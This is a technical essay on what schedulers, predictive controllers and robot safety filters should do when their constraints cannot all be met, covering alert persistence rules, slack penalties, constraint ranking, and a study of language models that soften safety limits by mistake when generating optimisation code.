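The evaluation compares the proposed scheduler with one that minimises latency alone and one that considers environmental impact but ignores the network. It uses three invented scenarios of five, eight and six sites. In the six-site scenario, some sites exceed their water permits in summer, others exceed their carbon ceilings, and the rest do not have enough power for all the workloads. The scheduler declared infeasibility in some cycles and returned no placement that broke a limit. Cruzes describes the results as qualitative and does not say how many cycles were infeasible. None of the three schedulers used penalties for breaking limits, so the evaluation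 did not test the claim that penalties would lead to violations.

Cruzes also timed an open-source solver on 15 random problems. At the largest size, with eight sites and twenty workloads, the median time was 0.12 seconds, but two of the five runs took 31 and 60 seconds. These times all fit within a five-minute cycle. However, all 15 problems had an optimal solution, so the timings do not show how long it takes to prove infeasibility. Six one-minute solves would overrun the cycle, and finding a conflict set by deletion could take many more than six.

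The digital twin, the procedure for relaxing limits and the use of conflict sets in investment planning are proposals. The paper reports no deployment and no trial with operators, so it provides no evidence that people make better decisions when they receive a conflict set.

### When a negative margin should trigger an alert

As Cruzes describes it, the scheduler would send the operator a conflict set in every infeasible cycle. At five-minute intervals that could mean 288 reports a day about the same shortage. A persistence rule would reduce this number.

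The rule needs a margin. Litres, grams and kilowatts have no natural common scale, but the scheduler can hold the site limits fixed and measure the margin on the remaining requirement, that every job runs. The best achievable margin is the number of jobs the sites can host minus the number that need a place, which in the example is 8 − 9 = −1.

Suppose six successive readings are +2, −1, +1, −1, −2 and −3, and consider three rules:

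- The any-negative rule alerts as soon as one reading is negative.
- The three-in-a-row rule alerts after three consecutive negative readings.
- The running-deficit rule starts with S = 0, replaces S with max(0, S − margin) at every reading, and alerts when S reaches 3.

| Reading | Margin | Negatives in a row | Running deficit S | Rule that first alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | 0 | |
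| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | Any-negative |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | 0 | |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 5 | −2 | 2 | 3 | Running-deficit |
| 6 | −3 | 3 | 6 | Three-in-a-row |

The any-negative rule alerts the operator at reading 2 to a shortage that is over by reading 3. The three-in-a-row rule is not triggered by that brief shortage, but it doesn't alert the operator to the lasting one until reading 6. The running-deficit rule, which statisticians call a cumulative sum, is not triggered by the brief shortage either, and it alerts the operator to the lasting one at reading 5 because it accounts for the size of the deficit.

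A rule that raises fewer false alerts usually also takes longer to report a real shortage. Suppose that measurement errors make one reading in ten negative when there is no real shortage. With readings every five minutes, the any-negative rule would raise about 29 false alerts a day. If the errors were independent, three in a row would occur only about once in 1,110 readings, or roughly every four days. But a real shortage would have to last ten minutes after its first negative reading before the operator was alerted. Errors in this system are unlikely to be independent, though, because carbon intensity is an estimate, and one that is too high may stay so for hours. In that case, waiting for two more readings would filter out very few false alerts. Raising the threshold of the running-deficit rule also reduces false alerts and delays real ones. Raising it from 3 to 6 would delay the alert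 in the table from reading 5 to reading 6.

The rules also miss different patterns of shortage. If the readings repeat the pattern −3, −3, +1, the three-in-a-row rule never alerts, although the system is short most of the time. The running-deficit rule alerts at the first reading. But it never alerts on the pattern −1, +2, −1, +2, because each surplus cancels the deficit before it. This is reasonable for batch jobs, because S is roughly the backlog of postponed work, which spare capacity can clear later. The running-deficit rule is wrong for a service that must answer users immediately, because later spare capacity cannot help a user whose request was not answered in time.

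Engineers in refineries and chemical plants have worked on the same problem for decades. Their main standard, ISA-18.2, dates from 2009 and became the basis for the international standard IEC 62682, according to *Applying alarm management* by Alford, Fitzpatrick and colleagues. Both standards cover the process industries, but much of their guidance also applies to data centres. A basic alarm in ISA-18.2 typically has a trigger value and an on-delay, an off-delay or a deadband. The three-in-a-row rule is a form of on-delay. A deadband keeps an alarm active until the measurement has recovered by a set amount beyond the trigger, so the alarm doesn't switch on and off when a margin hovers around zero. *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA that is often called EEMUA 191, also covers timers and counters for repeating alarms.

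A persistence rule can delay an alert only while the operator would still have time to respond. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that every alarm should have a defined response and leave operators enough time to carry it out. If a job must start by 22:00 and arranging space elsewhere takes an hour, the alert has to arrive by 21:00, even if the persistence rule has not yet been met. A scheduler with a forecast can do better than counting past readings by alerting when its forecast shows the shortage outlasting the time available.

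### Why to watch the best achievable margin

These rules should apply to the best achievable margin, because the margin of the placement in use can be negative even when a better plan exists. Using the current margin would take less computation, since the scheduler already has it without solving anything, but it could cause false alerts. Suppose there are only eight jobs, with four at A and four at C. Site A is over its water permit, but moving one job to C would put every site within its limits. The best achievable margin is zero, so an alert about insufficient capacity would be false.

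The opposite error is more serious. With nine jobs, the scheduler might postpone one and run the other eight within every limit. That placement has no negative margin, so an alert based on it would never sound, however often the scheduler postponed a job. The best achievable margin for all nine jobs is still −1, so the scheduler has to calculate that margin against the original requirement, before postponing any job or relaxing any limit.

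This calculation requires an extra solve, which doesn't always finish in time. The scheduler should count a reading as negative only if the solver has proved that no placement exists, and as unknown if time runs out first. It should send a separate notice after a long series of unknown readings, since it could otherwise miss a lasting shortage.

If the current placement's margin shows that a site is exceeding a legal or physical limit, the scheduler should still tell the operator without waiting for a persistence rule designed to detect insufficient capacity.

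### What the report should contain

Alford and colleagues point out that an alarm's name, description and trigger value may not be enough for an operator to know what to do, even when engineers worked out the right response while designing the alarm. They recommend linking instructions for that response to the alarm. For the scheduler, a useful report might look like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
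| Conflict set | All nine jobs must run, but A's water permit leaves room for three, C's power supply for five, and B is over its carbon ceiling |
| Strength of the evidence | The solver has proved that no placement exists |
| Size and duration | One job of 100 kilowatts has had no place since 15:00, and the forecast keeps B over its ceiling until 02:00 |
| What the system is doing | Eight jobs are running within all limits, and one batch job is waiting |
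| Who may relax what | The job's owner may extend its deadline, the energy manager may buy temporary power for C, and nobody on shift may relax the water permit or the carbon ceiling |
| Decision needed by | 22:00, the latest start that meets the job's deadline |

The conflict set alone would give the operator only the first row. The operator also needs the duration and the forecast to judge whether waiting will help, and the current action to know whether the company is breaking a rule now. Without the row on authority, an operator might relax whichever limit is easiest to change in the software. The company has to settle these responsibilities in advance. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2009), a rule from the US pipeline safety regulator, requires pipeline companies to define the roles and responsibilities of their control-room staff and to give them the information and training they need.

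Once a conflict appears to come from a lasting shortage, the report should go to whoever plans capacity, with the size of the shortfall over weeks and the cost of each possible repair. An operator can postpone a job but can't build a power connection during a shift. ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 limit alarms to indications that are meant for the operator and require a timely response. exida's *Alarm Management*, a page from a safety consultancy, adds that information for an engineer or a manager is not an alarm. If the report stays on the operator's screen, it becomes one more alarm that nobody there can clear. Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors*, a guidance page from an offshore safety body, lists long-active alarms as a sign of a problem with the alarm system. Such clutter is dangerous in an emergency. In the five hours before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff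 faced what HSE calls a barrage of alarms.

### Acknowledgement, escalation and suppression

Acknowledging an alert confirms that somebody has seen it, and it should not change the record of whether the shortage still exists. OPC Foundation's *4.8 Alarms*, part of an open specification for industrial software, defines an "active" state that shows the underlying situation is still present. An alarm can also be latched, so that it stays on until someone explicitly resets it, even if the measurement has returned to normal. Latching would suit a structural shortage that disappears every night and comes back every afternoon, because one mild night would not close the case. The capacity planner would close it after checking the cause.

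If nobody acknowledges the alert, the system should send it to someone else while there is still time to act. In the example, the scheduler could notify the operator at 15:10 and the shift manager at 15:40, leaving more than six hours before the deadline. It should also escalate if the operator acknowledges the alert but makes no decision, because the job still has nowhere to run. Alford and colleagues note that sending every alarm to a central control room isn't always effective, since the person who needs to respond may be walking around the plant or working off site.

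Operators also need a way to silence an alert they are already handling. Alarm systems call this shelving, and a time limit keeps it from becoming permanent. Rockwell Automation's *Shelve an alarm condition* describes a product in which a shelved alarm returns automatically when the set duration expires. The OPC specification distinguishes shelving from disabling. Software keeps processing a shelved alarm in the background but does not process a disabled alarm, which falls outside the ISA-18.2 model. A scheduler that follows this distinction would keep updating the running deficit while its alert is shelved, so the operator sees the full shortfall when the alert returns.

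US federal pipeline regulations, published in the eCFR, also require operators to identify, at least once each calendar month, any safety-related measuring points that have had their alarms inhibited or have kept forced or manual values for longer than the related maintenance or operating work required. In *Control Room Management*, a set of slides written for the Texas regulator, Herrin (2016) adds that the monthly analysis should include a process for correcting faulty alarms and returning them to service.

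The check on forced values also applies to a scheduler whose operator can relax limits. Suppose the operator raises C's power limit to 600 kilowatts for one night, with the energy manager's approval. All nine jobs now fit, the margin rises to zero and the alert stops. If nobody restores the old limit, the alert will stay off and C may run above its contracted supply for months. Cruzes' procedure lets the operator choose which limit to relax and by how much, but it sets no end date. Each relaxation should expire automatically, like a shelved alarm, and the scheduler should keep calculating the margin against the original limit until then.

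## A predictive controller that softens its limits

Unlike the data-centre scheduler, which could leave its jobs in place while an operator read the report, a refinery controller can't wait, because liquid keeps flowing and every valve has to be in some position. Many refineries and chemical plants use model predictive control (MPC), in which a computer plans ahead with a model of the plant. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes the control cycle. At each interval, typically every minute, the controller reads the latest measurements and computes a sequence of valve movements that should keep temperatures, levels and flows within their limits. It applies only the first movement, then computes a new plan from fresh measurements at the next interval.

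Suppose a tank contains 8 cubic metres of liquid and must not contain more than 10. Inflow and outflow are both 2 cubic metres a minute. The outlet valve can change the outflow by at most 1 each minute, to a maximum of 6. Then a fault upstream raises the inflow to 5.

| Minute | Outflow if the valve opens as fast as it can | Resulting level | Level if the outflow stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
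| 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |

Even if the valve opens as fast as it can, the level reaches 11, so no plan satisfies the limit. If the controller treats the limit as hard, its optimiser returns "infeasible" and the valve doesn't move, although opening it is clearly right. If the valve stays where it was, the tank holds twice its permitted volume after four minutes.

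### Why a valid plan does not guarantee the next one

A predictive controller is recursively feasible if a valid plan at one step guarantees a valid plan at the next. Some controllers lack this property even with perfect forecasts. Suppose the tank's controller correctly models the inflow as 5 but plans only one minute ahead. Raising the outflow to 3 brings the level to exactly 10, so the plan is valid. A minute later the level has to rise to at least 11, so no valid plan exists.

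The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a collection of states from which the controller can respect the limits indefinitely. For an inflow of 5, this set contains levels up to 7 if the outflow is 2, up to 9 if it is 3, and up to 10 if it is 4 or more. From each of these states, some valve movement leads to another state in the set, a property called control invariance. The guarantee then follows in four steps:

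1. The current plan respects all limits and ends in the terminal set.
2. The controller applies the first movement, and the plant moves to exactly the state that the model predicted.
3. The rest of the plan is still valid, but it is now one step too short.
4. Since it ends in the terminal set, one more movement exists that respects the limits and stays in the set. Adding that movement completes a valid plan.

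Step 2 assumes an exact model, correct measurements and no unexpected disturbance. The tank's controller had planned for a steady inflow of 2. At that inflow, with the outflow also at 2, any level up to 10 was in the terminal set. When the inflow jumped to 5, the highest safe level at that outflow fell to 7, and the tank was already at 8.

Step 4 can also fail, because the exact terminal set is hard to compute for a complicated system. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), a paper on robots, notes that numerical approximations of the set are generally not control invariant, so using one loses the guarantee.

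Designers can extend the guarantee to a chosen range of disturbances by keeping room in reserve, an approach called robust MPC. While the outflow is 2, the tank would have to stay at or below 7 to withstand a jump in inflow to 5, and at or below 4 to withstand a jump to 6. That reserve costs money, since the most profitable operating point of a plant often lies where several limits meet, as Qin and Badgwell note, but it may be worth the expense. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) compares a robust controller with one that softens its limits. The softened controller had a plan at every step but significantly violated safety-critical limits and oscillated widely, while the robust controller operated close to the limits without losing feasibility. A disturbance larger than the designer allowed for can still leave a robust controller without a plan.

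### Why engineers soften limits

Engineers soften limits, by adding slack variables with a penalty, so that the controller can always compute an input. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains that an infeasible problem leaves the controller with no input to send to the plant, which then needs an auxiliary controller. The paper expects infeasibility whenever a linear model controls a nonlinear plant, because of disturbances and errors in the model and the estimated state. Both this paper and *Beyond Terminal Constraints* cite Kerrigan and Maciejowski's *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (2000) for the slack-variable technique.

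Engineers normally soften limits on outputs, such as levels and temperatures, and keep limits on inputs hard, because a controller can always choose a valve position between closed and fully open but can't directly choose the level of a tank. Qin and Badgwell surveyed commercial controllers using data that vendors supplied from 1999 onwards. All the controllers offered hard limits on inputs, and all but one used soft limits on outputs when planning movements.

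For the tank, a softened problem with a high enough penalty weight returns the plan in the table. The valve starts to open at once, and the slack is 1 cubic metre in minutes 2 and 3. This is much better than no plan. But nonzero slack doesn't always mean that the limit was impossible to meet.

### What a non-zero slack means

Consider the problem of minimising *x*² subject to *x* ≥ 1. Its solution is *x* = 1. To soften the limit, add a slack *s* ≥ 0 with a penalty weight *r*:

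minimise *x*² + *r* × *s*, subject to *x* ≥ 1 − *s*

Below the limit, a small increase in *x* reduces the penalty by *r* per unit and raises the original objective by 2*x* per unit. These effects balance at *x* = *r*/2. With *r* = 1, the answer is *x* = 0.5, which violates the constraint by 0.5 even though the problem has a valid solution. With *r* = 2 or more, the answer is *x* = 1 and the slack is zero.

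Many controllers penalise the square of the slack instead. When *x* is below the limit, the objective is then *x*² + *r*(1 − *x*)². Its minimum is at *x* = *r*/(1 + *r*), which is less than 1 for every finite weight *r*.

| Weight *r* | *x* with a linear penalty | *x* with a squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.99 |

The squared penalty fails because a very small violation adds almost nothing to the penalty but still lowers the original objective. A lemma in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) gives a similar result for a limit on an input. If the preferred input is 3, the limit is 1 and squared deviations from the two have equal weight, the optimal input is 2, which leaves half of the excess.

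A penalty is exact if the softened problem has the same solution as the original whenever the original has one. The linear penalty in the example is exact when *r* is at least 2. That threshold is the dual value of the limit, the rate at which the minimum objective value rises as the limit tightens. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) derives a finite threshold of this kind for a controller that plans from recorded data. It also notes that a designer may choose a smaller weight to make the controller less cautious.

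Zero slack therefore always means that a valid plan exists under the model. Non-zero slack signals infeasibility only if the penalty is exact and its weight is large enough. Otherwise, a valid plan may exist but score worse than one that violates the limit, even after the penalty is included.

Choosing the weight is harder than this example suggests, because the threshold changes with the situation. If the limit were *x* ≥ 3, the threshold would be 6, and the old weight of 2 would give *x* = 1 with a slack of 2. The weight has to be at least as high as the highest threshold the controller will meet in operation. But *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* shows by example that a large linear term may also do harm. A designer with enough computing time can avoid choosing a weight by solving two problems. The first minimises the slack alone, so a non-zero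 result means that the model has no valid plan. The second minimises the original objective while holding the slack at that minimum.

The slack also describes a predicted plan, which the plant may not follow. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) shows how to soften an upper limit of 2.4 moles per litre on a product's concentration, and warns that applying a softened limit to predictions without disturbances doesn't guarantee that the disturbed plant will respect it. An operator therefore needs the measured margin as well as the slack.

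### When two limits conflict

Adding a second limit to the example, *x* ≤ 0.4, makes the problem infeasible. With linear penalties on both limits, the answer depends on the weights. As *x* increases from 0.4 to 1, the penalty for violating *x* ≥ 1 falls at a rate equal to its weight, while the rest of the objective rises at a rate equal to the weight on *x* ≤ 0.4 plus 2*x*. If the weights on *x* ≥ 1 and *x* ≤ 0.4 are 3 and 10, the rise is always faster than the fall, so the answer is *x* = 0.4. With the weights swapped, the fall is always faster and the answer is *x* = 1.

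| Weight on *x* ≥ 1 | Weight on *x* ≤ 0.4 | *x* with linear penalties | *x* with squared penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.68 |

Whoever sets the weights decides which limit the controller will break, perhaps without realising it. With weights of 11 and 10, even linear penalties break both limits. The squared penalties break both in every row. Qin and Badgwell raised this objection to softening long before Rousseas and colleagues did. The weights act like the penalty prices that electricity-market operators publish for overloaded lines, but a plant's operators may never see the weights.

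*A Control Co-Design Framework to Achieve Solution Feasibility in Energy System Optimization Problems* (Jahan and Docimo, 2026) reports the same sensitivity in the design of a battery and its controller for a small power grid. No design satisfied both the limit on tracking error and the limit on control effort. With squared penalties weighted 0.4 on tracking error and 0.6 on control effort, control effort nearly stayed within its limit. With weights of 0.999 and 0.001, both measures were well outside their limits. The problem remained infeasible when Jahan and Docimo relaxed only the limit on control effort, so no allowed design could meet the limit on tracking error. Putting almost all the weight on tracking error therefore sacrificed the limit on control effort for one that could not be met.

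### Ranking the limits

A designer can rank the limits by importance instead of weighting them. The optimiser then satisfies as many as it can, starting from the top, and relaxes the first one it cannot satisfy. If *x* ≤ 0.4 ranks first in the example, the answer is *x* = 0.4 whatever units the limits use. Industry has long used this approach. Two products in Qin and Badgwell's survey, HIECON and PFC, ranked their hard output limits and dropped the low-priority ones when the problem became infeasible.

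A ranking is easier to inspect than a set of weights because a plant manager can read the list and object to it. It is also rigid, since the optimiser will accept any violation of a lower-ranked limit to avoid a tiny violation of a higher-ranked one. The order therefore has to reflect importance. Jahan and Docimo instead rank limits by how often a few trial designs violate them, and relax the most frequently violated first. This finds a workable design quickly, but if a safety limit were the hardest to meet, the method would relax it first. Their method suits cases where every limit is negotiable.

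Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, tested strict ranking in simulated robot tasks. Their method, TierCEM, builds on the cross-entropy method, which draws many random plans, keeps the best few and draws the next batch from around them. TierCEM applies the limits as filters, starting with the most important. If none of the remaining plans satisfies a limit, TierCEM keeps those that violate it least and does not apply the less important limits in that round.

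In the first experiment, a point had to reach a goal along a lane that passed through a forbidden disk, so it had to leave the lane or cross the disk. Each planner planned eight steps ahead, drew 1,200 plans in each of ten rounds, and executed four steps before planning again. The researchers ran each method 20 times with avoiding the disk ranked above staying in the lane, and 20 times with the order reversed. The table combines the results from both orders.

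| Method | Runs reaching the goal | Runs breaking the higher-ranked limit | Runs breaking the lower-ranked limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM | 40 of 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Separate weights, in a ratio of 25 to 1 | 40 of 40 | 0 | 40 |
| One weight for both limits | 40 of 40 | 31 | 32 |
| Limits first, then the task | 0 of 40 | 0 | 0 |

TierCEM broke only the lower-ranked limit, whichever way the two limits were ranked. Well-chosen weights did equally well and didn't have to be very precise. With five pairs of weights in ratios between 10 to 1 and 25 to 1, the weighted controller broke the more important limit in at most two runs out of 20. TierCEM avoids tuning these weights but needs other tuning. When the researchers reduced the initial variance of the random plans from 1 to 0.75, TierCEM reached the goal in two of five runs with one order and none of five with the other.

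In both orders, progress towards the goal ranked above the lane and the disk. With progress ranked last, TierCEM kept both limits by leaving the point where it was. For a safety application, the rank of progress matters more than the order of the two limits, because it determines whether the system stops or breaks a limit.

TierCEM can also relax a limit when a valid plan exists, because an empty filter means only that none of the currently sampled plans passed. In one variation, the researchers moved the disk partly out of the lane. When the disk was ranked above the lane, all ten runs reached the goal without breaking either limit. When the lane was ranked first, four of the ten runs crossed the disk, even though a path that broke neither limit existed.

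A harder task, in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, gave a similar result. With the disk limit ranked first, TierCEM broke the disk limit in 0.5 per cent of steps and the lane limit in 65 per cent. The planner that puts limits first moved the block about as close to the goal and broke each limit in less than half a per cent of steps. So most of TierCEM's violations were avoidable. TierCEM had a clear advantage only when the researchers moved the goal further away. At the greatest distance, its block ended 31 pixels from the goal on average, compared with 88 for the limits-first planner. TierCEM still broke the lane limit in 57 per cent of steps at that distance.

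These tests used exact positions. When a learned model predicted the outcomes from images, TierCEM broke the higher-ranked disk limit in 10 per cent of steps. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues say that safety-critical use would require appropriate guarantees.

The published algorithm returns a plan without reporting which limit it relaxed. It identifies the blocking filter in every round, so adding a report would be easy. The algorithm should report only that no sampled plan passed the filter.

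### What happens if nobody logs the slack

DMC-plus, one of the products in Qin and Badgwell's survey, switched itself off with a warning if a large disturbance prevented it from bringing certain variables, such as a steadily rising level, to rest. They suggest using a soft limit instead, so that the controller keeps running and can recover if the disturbance fades. This is probably better for the plant, but it removes the warning that came with the shutdown unless somebody programs a new one.

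Suppose the tank's inflow jumps to 5 every few days and the softened controller lets the level peak at 11. Over the following year the outlet valve stiffens until it moves at half its former speed, and the same disturbance now takes the level to 15.5. The solver still returns a plan every minute with a normal status, and the level returns to normal after each peak. If the software discards the slack, the controller relaxes its limit without reporting it, and a growing structural problem looks like successful control. A log of the slack and the measured level would show the peaks getting higher.

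The type of penalty determines how useful such a log is. With a squared penalty, the slack is above zero whenever relaxing the limit would improve the objective, even if a valid plan exists. Since plants make the most money close to their limits, an alarm on that slack could sound almost constantly. An exact penalty with a large enough weight, or the separate solve that minimises the slack, gives a signal that works with a persistence rule like the scheduler's.

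The log must also record the margin on the original limit, because some designers tighten a limit before they soften it. *Distributed Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems under Topological Constraints* (2026) softened the minimum distance between robots with a squared penalty, because feasibility was not guaranteed in real experiments. It also slightly enlarged the required distance to reduce the risk of collisions, and its controllers computed collision-free trajectories. In such a system, a small slack may use up only the added distance, leaving the robots as far apart as the original limit requires.

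Another safeguard is to cap the slack, as *GP--RL--MPC* does with its concentration limit. The plan may then exceed 2.4 moles per litre by up to a set amount. If no plan can meet the relaxed limit, the solver reports infeasibility again. This restores the warning for large violations, but the plant then needs a backup action.

### Language models that soften a limit unasked

An engineer decides which limits these controllers soften, but a language model may soften one by mistake when it turns a written problem into an optimisation model. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes this error in a catalogue of faults in such models. In its example, the stock in a chemical plant's intermediate tank must never fall below a safety level. The generated code replaces this limit with a cost penalty for any shortfall. If the penalty is too low, the optimiser lets the stock fall below the safety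 level to save money.

Suppose the safety level is 50 tonnes, the tank contains 40, and each additional tonne costs 30. With a penalty of 20 per missing tonne, the cheapest plan buys nothing. With a penalty of 100, it buys ten tonnes for 300, as the correct model would. A test that compares only the optimal cost would pass a generated model with this higher penalty. But if the supplier can deliver only six tonnes, the correct model is infeasible, while the generated one returns a plan that leaves the tank four tonnes short and labels it "optimal".

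Li and colleagues show that matching the expected optimal value is weak evidence of a correct model. They had experts label 6,292 optimisation models generated by thirteen language models. For some of the language models, up to 31.1 per cent of the answers with the right optimal value still contained an error. Softened limits may account for only a small part of these errors. They belong to a family of 18 types of error in the objective, and the experts found errors from that family in only 92 of the 6,292 models. The experts labelled the family but not the exact type, so the frequency of softened limits is unknown.

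Li and colleagues' detector, also called OptArgus, uses several language-model agents to check different parts of the model. It raised no false alarm on 85 per cent of 484 correct models, compared with 48 per cent for a single agent. On 1,266 models with one planted error each, its first diagnosis named the exact type of error in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the single agent. It is useful for a first review, but it would miss too many errors to be the only check on a safety limit. A company could also run the generated model on a case it knows to be impossible, such as the six-tonne delivery, and confirm that the solver reports infeasibility.

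## A robot safety filter whose constraints conflict

A refinery controller revises its plan about once a minute, but a moving robot may need a new command fifty or a hundred times a second. Engineers can protect such a robot with a safety filter, a small program between the task software and the motors. Kim, Menon and colleagues explain in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) that task software, including learned policies, often comes without formal safety guarantees. The filter therefore checks every proposed command and changes it only when necessary.

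The filter uses a safety function *h*, which measures the constraint margin of the robot's present state. The filter doesn't wait for *h* to reach zero. It requires at every moment that *h* fall no faster than *a* × *h*, where the designer chooses the rate *a*:

minimise (*u* − proposed command)²

subject to: rate of change of *h* ≥ −*a* × *h*, and *u* within the motor limits

This is a quadratic program, meaning that it has a squared objective and linear constraints. It is small enough to solve with very little computing time. If the condition always holds, *h* shrinks by at most a fixed proportion each second and never reaches zero. With *a* = 1 per second, the filter lets a robot approach a stationary wall at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, and at up to 0.5 metres per second from 0.5 metres away. If the task software commands 1 metre per second, the filter leaves the command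 unchanged at 2 metres and halves it at 0.5 metres.

Control theorists call *h* a control barrier function if some command satisfies the condition in every safe state. Designers often use a function without showing that the real motors can always produce such a command. In *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show that a simple formula gives the command when there is one safety function and the motors have no limits. With motor limits, there may be no command that satisfies both the limits and the safety condition. Adding a second safety function can have the same effect, even without motor limits.

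### Two closing walls

Suppose a robot stands midway between two walls that are 1 metre apart, each closing at 1 metre per second. The robot is small enough to treat as a point, and its velocity *u* is positive to the right. Both margins are 0.5 metres. The left margin changes at a rate of *u* − 1 and the right one at −*u* − 1, so the filter requires

*u* − 1 ≥ −0.5*a*  and  −*u* − 1 ≥ −0.5*a*

With *a* = 1, the first condition requires *u* ≥ 0.5 and the second requires *u* ≤ −0.5. The filter is infeasible, although the robot hasn't touched anything and both of its safety margins are still positive. With *a* = 3, the filter is feasible because any velocity between −0.5 and 0.5 satisfies both conditions. The robot is then allowed to stay where it is, but the walls will still meet in half a second.

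Adding the two conditions shows that a solution exists only while the gap between the walls is at least 2/*a* metres, wherever the robot stands. The gap closes at 2 metres per second, so the filter stops having a solution 1/*a* seconds before the walls meet. The last two columns of this table give the best achievable margin of the filter's two conditions, in metres per second.

| Time until the walls meet | Gap | With *a* = 1 | With *a* = 3 |
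|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2 m | 0 | +2 |
| 0.5 s | 1 m | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.33 s | 0.67 m | −0.67 | 0 |
| 0.1 s | 0.2 m | −0.9 | −0.7 |

An infeasible filter can therefore give an early warning, but a designer who raises *a* to get rid of the error will get that warning later. At *a* = 100, it would come a hundredth of a second before contact.

The warning can also be false. If the walls were about to stop half a metre apart, the robot would be safe, but the filter with *a* = 1 would still be infeasible. The condition is stricter than safety requires, so its failure doesn't prove that a collision is unavoidable. Relaxing the rate would be reasonable if the walls were about to stop but dangerous otherwise, and a filter that uses only information about the present instant can't distinguish these cases.

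### Letting the optimiser relax the rate

Zeng and colleagues' optimal-decay method automates the relaxation by replacing *a* × *h* with *ω* × *a* × *h* and letting the optimiser choose the multiplier *ω* together with the command. The objective penalises the squared difference between *ω* and a preferred value, normally 1.

Zeng and colleagues prove that this program has exactly one solution whenever *h* is positive and the permitted commands form a convex set. As long as *h* is positive, a large enough *ω* permits any rate of fall, so the safety condition cannot rule out every command. But at *h* = 0, *ω* has no effect because it multiplies *h*. The guarantee therefore applies to one instant at a time, and they acknowledge that *h* may still reach zero and turn negative. Lasting safety requires the system to start inside an invariant set, like the terminal set of a predictive controller,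 and they note that computing one is usually intractable for nonlinear systems.

If this method used one shared multiplier, it would return a command at every step between the closing walls until contact, and would never report a problem. With *a* = 1, it would need *ω* = 2 when the gap is 1 metre and *ω* = 10 when the gap is 20 centimetres.

Zeng and colleagues tested their method on simulated cruise control. A car with a target speed of 30 metres per second approaches a vehicle travelling at 16, starting 100 metres behind it. The safety function *h* is the distance minus 1.8 times the car's speed, and the brakes can supply a force of up to a quarter of the car's weight. At a starting speed of 32, *h* is 42.4 metres. Even under full braking, *h* initially falls by about 11 metres per second because the car is much faster than the vehicle ahead. With *a* = 0.5, the filter allows *h* to fall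 by 21 metres per second, so it has a solution at first. But the allowed rate shrinks along with *h*, until even full braking can't keep *h* from falling too fast.

The ordinary filter became infeasible in the runs that started at 30 and 32 metres per second, but not at 26 and 28. With a penalty weight of 100 million, the optimal-decay filter stayed safe in all four runs. Its multiplier differed from 1 only when the safety condition and the brake limit conflicted. The car could still keep its distance in the runs where the ordinary filter became infeasible, so relaxing the rate was the right response.

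They then repeated the run from 32 metres per second with a penalty weight of 100. The car broke the distance rule after about four seconds, even though every program had a solution until *h* reached zero. A short calculation shows that full braking from the start would have kept *h* above 15 metres, so the violation was avoidable. With a low squared penalty, the optimiser can relax a condition that it could have met, as with the softened limits of a predictive controller. Here, the car used up distance that it later needed.

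An engineer could log the multiplier *ω* to replace the lost warning. With the high weight, the log shows when the original condition became impossible and how much the filter relaxed it, as a log of the slack does in a predictive controller.

### Choosing which conditions to keep

The optimal-decay filter keeps its safety condition but weakens it. Rousseas and colleagues, who object to slack variables, instead drop some soft constraints and keep the others at full strength. To test quickly whether a given selection of constraints is feasible, they use a linear program based on Farkas' lemma. In effect, the program searches for a set of margins that some command could produce, with a margin of at least zero for every constraint in force.

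For the walls with *a* = 1, the two margins add up to −1 for every velocity, as they did for the pipe, so the test fails. If the controller drops the left wall's constraint, the left margin may be negative, so a right margin of 0 with a left margin of −1 passes the test. The robot would then drive into the left wall. Dropping constraints makes sense only for limits that the robot is allowed to break.

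The linear program also maximises the margins of the dropped constraints. If a margin is non-negative, the controller can reinstate that constraint without losing feasibility. The faster of the two selection algorithms repeats this step. It can miss a better selection because it only narrows the set of commands it started with. The slower algorithm also tries switching constraints one at a time, starting with those that seem, from their margins, to matter least to feasibility.

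In the simulations, a robot had 30 seconds to reach a goal while avoiding as many circular zones as possible. It could move at up to 1 metre per second along each axis. Half the zones stood still and half moved at a constant speed of 2. The results below are for 50 random environments with 100 zones each.

| Method | Constraints dropped, average | Constraints dropped, maximum | Time, average | Time, maximum |
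|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reinstatement | 2.1% | 14% | 38 ms | 50 ms |
| With individual switches, search depth 5 | 2.0% | 15% | 48 ms | 73 ms |
| Chinneck's heuristic, which uses slack variables | 2.2% | 29% | 36 ms | 175 ms |
| A heuristic based on Lagrange multipliers | 13.6% | 51% | 48 ms | 91 ms |

The improvement over Chinneck's heuristic is in the worst cases; the averages are nearly equal. The worst case matters more for a robot, because a late command can be as harmful as a wrong one. But a filter that runs 50 times a second has only 20 milliseconds per command, and none of the methods was that fast with 100 zones on the laptop in this experiment.

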